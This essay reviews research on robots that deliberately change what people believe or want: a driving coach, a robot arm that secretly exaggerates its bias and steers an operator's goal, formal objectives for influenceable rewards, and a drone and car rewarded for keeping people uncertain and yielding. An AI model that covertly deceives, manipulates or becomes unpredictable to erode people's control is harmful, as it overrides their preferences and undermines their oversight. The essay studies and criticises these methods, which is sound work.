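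The sum is over the segments, and the score is based on how closely the student's driving matches the expert's. For example, braking gets a high value if help makes a large difference where braking matters. During five minutes of coached practice, the student fully controls whichever of steering, brake or throttle has the highest value, while the automatic driver keeps its 80 percent share of the other two.

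Fifty people took part, none of whom had driven on a racetrack. For the first 20, Srivastava and colleagues compared the system's choice of skill with the judgment of a professional racing coach who watched videos of the students. The choices matched more than 90 percent of the time when students had received strong help. Accuracy was significantly lower when the calculation left out the assisted laps. This supports the system's premise that a student's response to help provides information that unaided mistakes don't.

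The other 30 people either practiced with Z-COACH or practiced alone for the same five minutes. Everyone then drove three laps without assistance.

| Average change from the first unassisted laps to the last | Practice alone | Z-COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time, for completed laps | −11 seconds | −29 seconds |
| Times the car crossed lane lines or left the track | −3.4 | −33.5 |
| Jerk, a measure of abrupt driving | +2.1 | −6.6 |
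| Laps completed within three minutes | +7 percentage points | +28 percentage points |

The differences between the groups in lap time, lane crossings and jerk were statistically significant, but the difference in completed laps was not. This is stronger evidence of learning than the arm study offers, because the students had to drive alone. But the last laps came in the same session as the practice, so they measure what Basalp and colleagues call short-term learning. Srivastava and colleagues report no later test.

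It is also unclear which part of the coaching helped. Z-COACH students were told which skill to work on, and the car took over most of the rest. No group heard the advice while driving an ordinary car, and none had the car coach a randomly chosen skill. Some of the gain may have come just from telling beginners what to practice.

Students found the coached practice significantly more challenging than the general assistance they had received earlier, and about equally helpful. One student whose coaching targeted steering noticed no improvement while practicing, but was sure of having improved once the final laps began. By contrast, the people Tian and colleagues' robot taught never used the same biased arm again without the teacher, which may be partly why they noticed no improvement.

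## When may a robot change what a person believes or wants?

Teaching someone how a robot arm moves changes what they believe. Tian and colleagues also simulated robots that change what people want. In these simulations, the arm has no bias and the person already understands how it moves, but the robot has information that counts against the person's goal.

In one task, the simulated person steers the arm to put an object in one of three trays. Only one tray has enough room, which the robot's sensors detect but the person doesn't notice. In the other task, the person wants to pick up a cup and prefers to move the arm toward it in a straight line. The robot has information that grasps made this way tend to fail, and that moving above the cup and then straight down works more often.

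Tian and colleagues assume that the "robot knows best". Its reward in the tray task is

r_R = −(x − θ*)ᵀQ(x − θ*) − uᵀRu − |u − u_H|²

where θ* is the position of the tray with room. For the cup, θ* stands for the weights Q and R that favor the path from above.

Unlike the teaching reward, this formula has no term for the person's internal model, yet the robot still steers the person. The last term helps to explain why. It penalizes the robot for overriding the person as long as they disagree, and the penalty disappears once they agree. Without this term, the robot could override the person at every step and would never need their agreement. Tian and colleagues include the penalty to limit interference, but it also gives the robot a reason to change the person's mind.

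The robot that planned with a learned model of how people change intervened strongly at first and less later, and it kept the task cost low. Tian and colleagues compared it with an assistant that assumed people never change. This assistant intervened too weakly to change the person's mind, so the two continued to disagree. Eventually it "gives up", as Tian and colleagues put it, and carries out the person's commands unaltered.

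Tian and colleagues tested no real participants on these tasks, only simulated people. In the tray task, the simulated person holds a probability for each tray and updates it by Bayes' rule. As the paper prints the rule, the person oddly treats the executed command as evidence of what they themselves want.

Suppose there are two trays, one unit to the left and right of the arm, and the person is 90 percent sure they want the left one, which is full. With the true b of 0.5 from the earlier example, a person who wants the left tray commands −0.781 on average, and one who wants the right tray commands 0.781. If the robot responds to a typical leftward command with an equal push to the right, the two cancel and the person learns nothing. If it pushes three times as hard, the arm carries out a command of 0.781. Someone who wants the right tray is about 55 times as likely to give that command as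 someone who wants the left, so after one step the person is 86 percent sure they want the right one.

Nobody has told this person that the left tray is full. A real operator whose robot arm veered right might look at the trays and see the problem, but might also fight the arm or decide that it was broken. The simulations show that a planner can find and exploit a known way of changing someone's goal, but not that real people's goals can be changed that way. Because Tian and colleagues measure the cost of the task by θ*, a low cost means that the result fit the robot's objective, which is good for the person only if the robot was right about what was best.

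### Facts, goals and preferences

Correcting a false belief about physics is the easiest kind of influence to justify. How a robot arm responds doesn't depend on what the operator believes, and an operator who wants to reach a cup has good reason to want to understand that response accurately. The operator can also check the lesson later by using the arm without help.

The person at the trays has also made a factual mistake, but this one has given them the wrong goal. They presumably want to put the object in a tray that can hold it, and have picked one that can't. Tian and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one could see the person's reward as fixed while their subgoals change, but add that robots will often fail to represent this hierarchy. A robot with better information could share it, for instance by lighting up the tray with room, but the robot in their example can only push.

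In the cup example, it matters why the person likes the straight path. If they think it is the most reliable way to get the cup, they have made another factual mistake, and would probably change their mind if they heard how often such grasps fail. But they may want to keep the arm from passing over a laptop, or may just like moving it that way. Then the failure rate is only one consideration, and a robot that steers them to the other path has replaced their preference with its designer's.

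The planner treats a mistaken goal and a real preference the same way, because each is a value of θ_H that differs from θ*. The person's commands may not show which of the two the person has.

### Did the arm deceive its students?

Even when a robot corrects a false belief, its method can be objectionable, as with the exaggerated bias in the user study. A common definition of deception is intentionally causing someone to believe something false. The robot's objective was for participants to form a true belief about the bias, which counts in its favor.

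But the method depends on a different false belief, that the arm was only following the operator's commands. The operator still believes this even when their estimate of the arm's response ends up close to the truth. So undisclosed exaggeration deceives people about who is moving the arm.

Tian and colleagues don't discuss deception, and they don't report what they told participants about the robot's interventions. An ethics board approved the study, and the stakes were low. With a wheelchair or a surgical robot, someone who discovered the exaggeration might stop trusting the machine, even about the parts of the lesson that were true.

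Telling people in advance would remove most of the problem. Volunteers in a blinded drug trial agree not to know whether they are getting the drug, and a trainee could likewise agree to let the robot sometimes exaggerate its faults without saying when. Not knowing when, the trainee couldn't correct for the exaggeration precisely, though they might discount everything they saw. Nobody has tested advance notice with the arm.

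People who sign up for training want their beliefs about the robot to improve, so they naturally consent to having those beliefs changed. But someone who asks a robot for help with a tray hasn't agreed to let it change which tray they want.

### Whose preferences should count?

When a robot changes what a person wants, it also changes the standard the person uses to judge the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem for AI systems in general in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Dragan co-wrote both this paper and the one on human learning.

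A *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, extends an ordinary MDP with a set of possible "cognitive states". A person's cognitive state, θ, includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which scores every possible step, including steps taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. The model can therefore represent someone who is content with a situation that would have horrified them before their cognitive state changed.

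One of their examples is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and being nudged at −100. A nudge energizes her, and she then scores being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. No policy is best by both sets of scores.

In another example, with the same numbers as Diana's, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who will then want more conspiracy theories. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but object to converting Bob, so a designer can't decide whose scores to use from the mathematics alone.

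Tian and colleagues put θ_H into the planner's state, which lets a single reward function depend on it. Carroll and colleagues argue that this either leaves open when a robot may change θ_H or implicitly answers that question by scoring each moment with the person's θ_H at that moment. In their example of the second case, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they score the same two actions at 25 and 20. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximizes this total will influence the person, even though in either state they would rather be left alone.

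Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on natural change, and can still reward influence |
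| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits little but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, one step ahead | Can still reward influence, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | Those of one chosen θ* | Somebody has to choose θ* |
| ParetoUD | Those of every θ the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

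Assuming that the robot knows best amounts to using a *privileged reward*. In the tray task, the robot scores the outcome by θ*, whatever the person wants before or after. The one addition is a penalty for overriding the person, which gives some weight to their current command. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with a privileged reward if the chosen θ* leads to good behavior, but they object that choosing it takes a value judgment, which is hard to get right in complex settings. The judgment is easy for the tray if the person only wants the object to fit, but for the cup a designer would need to know why the person prefers the straight path.

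### Comparing the robot with doing nothing

ParetoUD, the most cautious of the eight objectives, includes a test that Carroll and colleagues call *unambiguous desirability*. A policy π passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the total reward that the person would expect if they scored everything by R_θ. In other words, every version of the person that the system could bring about, including the present one, must like the policy at least as much as having the system do nothing. If several policies pass, ParetoUD picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some θ without making it worse for another. For a shared-control arm, doing nothing has a clear meaning, which is to carry out the person's commands unaltered.

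Suppose the person in the tray task gives 10 points to a good outcome and takes off 1 for being steered. If θ is only a belief about which tray has room, they want an object in a tray that holds it both before and after steering. Judged by what actually happens, steering scores 9 and inaction scores 0, so steering passes. Suppose instead that θ is the tray they ultimately want, full or not. By their original θ, steering scores −1 and inaction scores 10, so steering fails, even though the person would approve afterwards, by 9 to 0.

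This reasoning requires the robot to separate beliefs from preferences. Carroll and colleagues think that a mere change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change in reward, and they mention scoring outcomes by correct beliefs as one option. But they note that existing methods for learning rewards mix the two. A robot that asked the person which tray they wanted would hear "the left one" in both cases. It could learn more by telling the person that the left tray is full and seeing whether they still aim for it. If they do, the robot has learned that its θ* was wrong, and if they don't, it no longer needs to steer them.

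Philosophers have proposed similar tests for nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if people are better off afterwards by their own judgment. Richard Pettigrew objected that a nudge could pass this test by manipulating people into approving of it, and suggested that they should approve both before and after. Unambiguous desirability extends his suggestion to long sequences of actions. Steering someone away from the tray they ultimately want would pass Paul and Sunstein's test but not Pettigrew's. People's own judgment gives little support even to the arm's physics lessons, since participants didn't notice any improvement.

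A test this cautious may permit only inaction. It forbids the trainer from nudging Diana because she objects when she is tired, though some people would be glad of a trainer who ignored that objection. It does allow help when a person's possible selves agree on something. In another example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every version of Taylor thinks that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. When only inaction passes the test, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

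Leaving influence out of a robot's model doesn't stop the robot from influencing people. Carroll and colleagues argue that most systems that interact with people will affect their preferences whether or not anyone intends it. The assistant that assumed people never change is an example. Whenever it added to a command, it altered the evidence from which the simulated person learned what they wanted, and its designer would have had no way to predict the effect. This is a good argument for modeling influence, but it doesn't justify rewarding a robot for influencing people.

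### Influence that serves the robot

The tray robot was at least working toward something the person would probably welcome. Sagheb and colleagues, including Bajcsy, studied robots whose interests conflict with people's. They list the 2023 paper among methods that "manipulate the human's actions to increase the robot's reward". That description fits the tray robot well but the teaching robot less well, because most of the teaching robot's gain comes from the person's beliefs becoming more accurate.

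In the first experiment by Tian and colleagues, people shared a simulated road with an autonomous car whose reward rose as the human driver slowed down. The drivers earned points for making progress. The car planned with a standard game-theoretic model in which people respond the same way every time. Forty-five people took part online and ten used a steering wheel. Each met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. By the end, they had learned to disregard the car or drive around it, except at the roundabout in the online group, where participants had rarely yielded from the start.

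Sagheb and colleagues then tried to make the influence last. Eleven people carried blocks across a room while a drone crossed their path, 25 times with a game-theoretic controller and 25 times with a new one. The new controller was rewarded for keeping people uncertain about the drone's objective. In practice, it made the drone switch at random between yielding early and yielding only when someone came close. With the new controller, the drone spent significantly less time backing away from people.

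In the last study, 20 people drove alongside an autonomous car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection with each of three controllers: a game-theoretic controller, the same controller with random noise added, and a new one that modeled how drivers' responses change over time. The new controller held drivers back more than the other two did and caused fewer collisions at the intersection. Drivers found it less predictable than the others and felt they had to change their own driving more.

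Sagheb and colleagues explain that people who can anticipate a robot can plan around its influence. This gives drivers a reason to want predictable robots, because being able to disregard a machine is part of staying in control. The drone's bonus rewards it for taking some of that control away. The bonus also conflicts with any duty to disclose, since a drone that announced when it would yield would lose its advantage. Teaching avoids this conflict in the long run, because a lesson about a robot arm succeeds when the operator can predict what the arm will do.

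The autonomous car would also fail the comparison with inaction. Drivers scored points for speed, which reduced the car's reward, so most would have preferred it to stay out of their way. But that test covers only one person's preferences, and a road has many users. A car that never influenced an unwilling driver might never merge, and slowing a speeding driver protects everyone nearby. Sagheb and colleagues give safe speeds as a motivation for their work. In the experiments, however, the car was rewarded for slowing people down at any speed, so the results show how to sustain influence but not that it made anyone's speed safer.

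Pandya's doctoral thesis, *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), treats safety as part of the purpose of a robot's influence. Pandya, who also co-wrote the drone paper, finds that robots that reason about their influence on a person can work with that person more efficiently without being less safe. The thesis covers only single interactions, so it doesn't show whether people would start to disregard such a robot after a dozen encounters.

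Preventing a collision is also easier to justify than gaining the right of way. Nearly everyone would approve of it, both beforehand and afterward, and a car may have only a second to act, which is too short to explain or ask first. A robot arm beside three trays, however, has time to tell the person that one of them is full.
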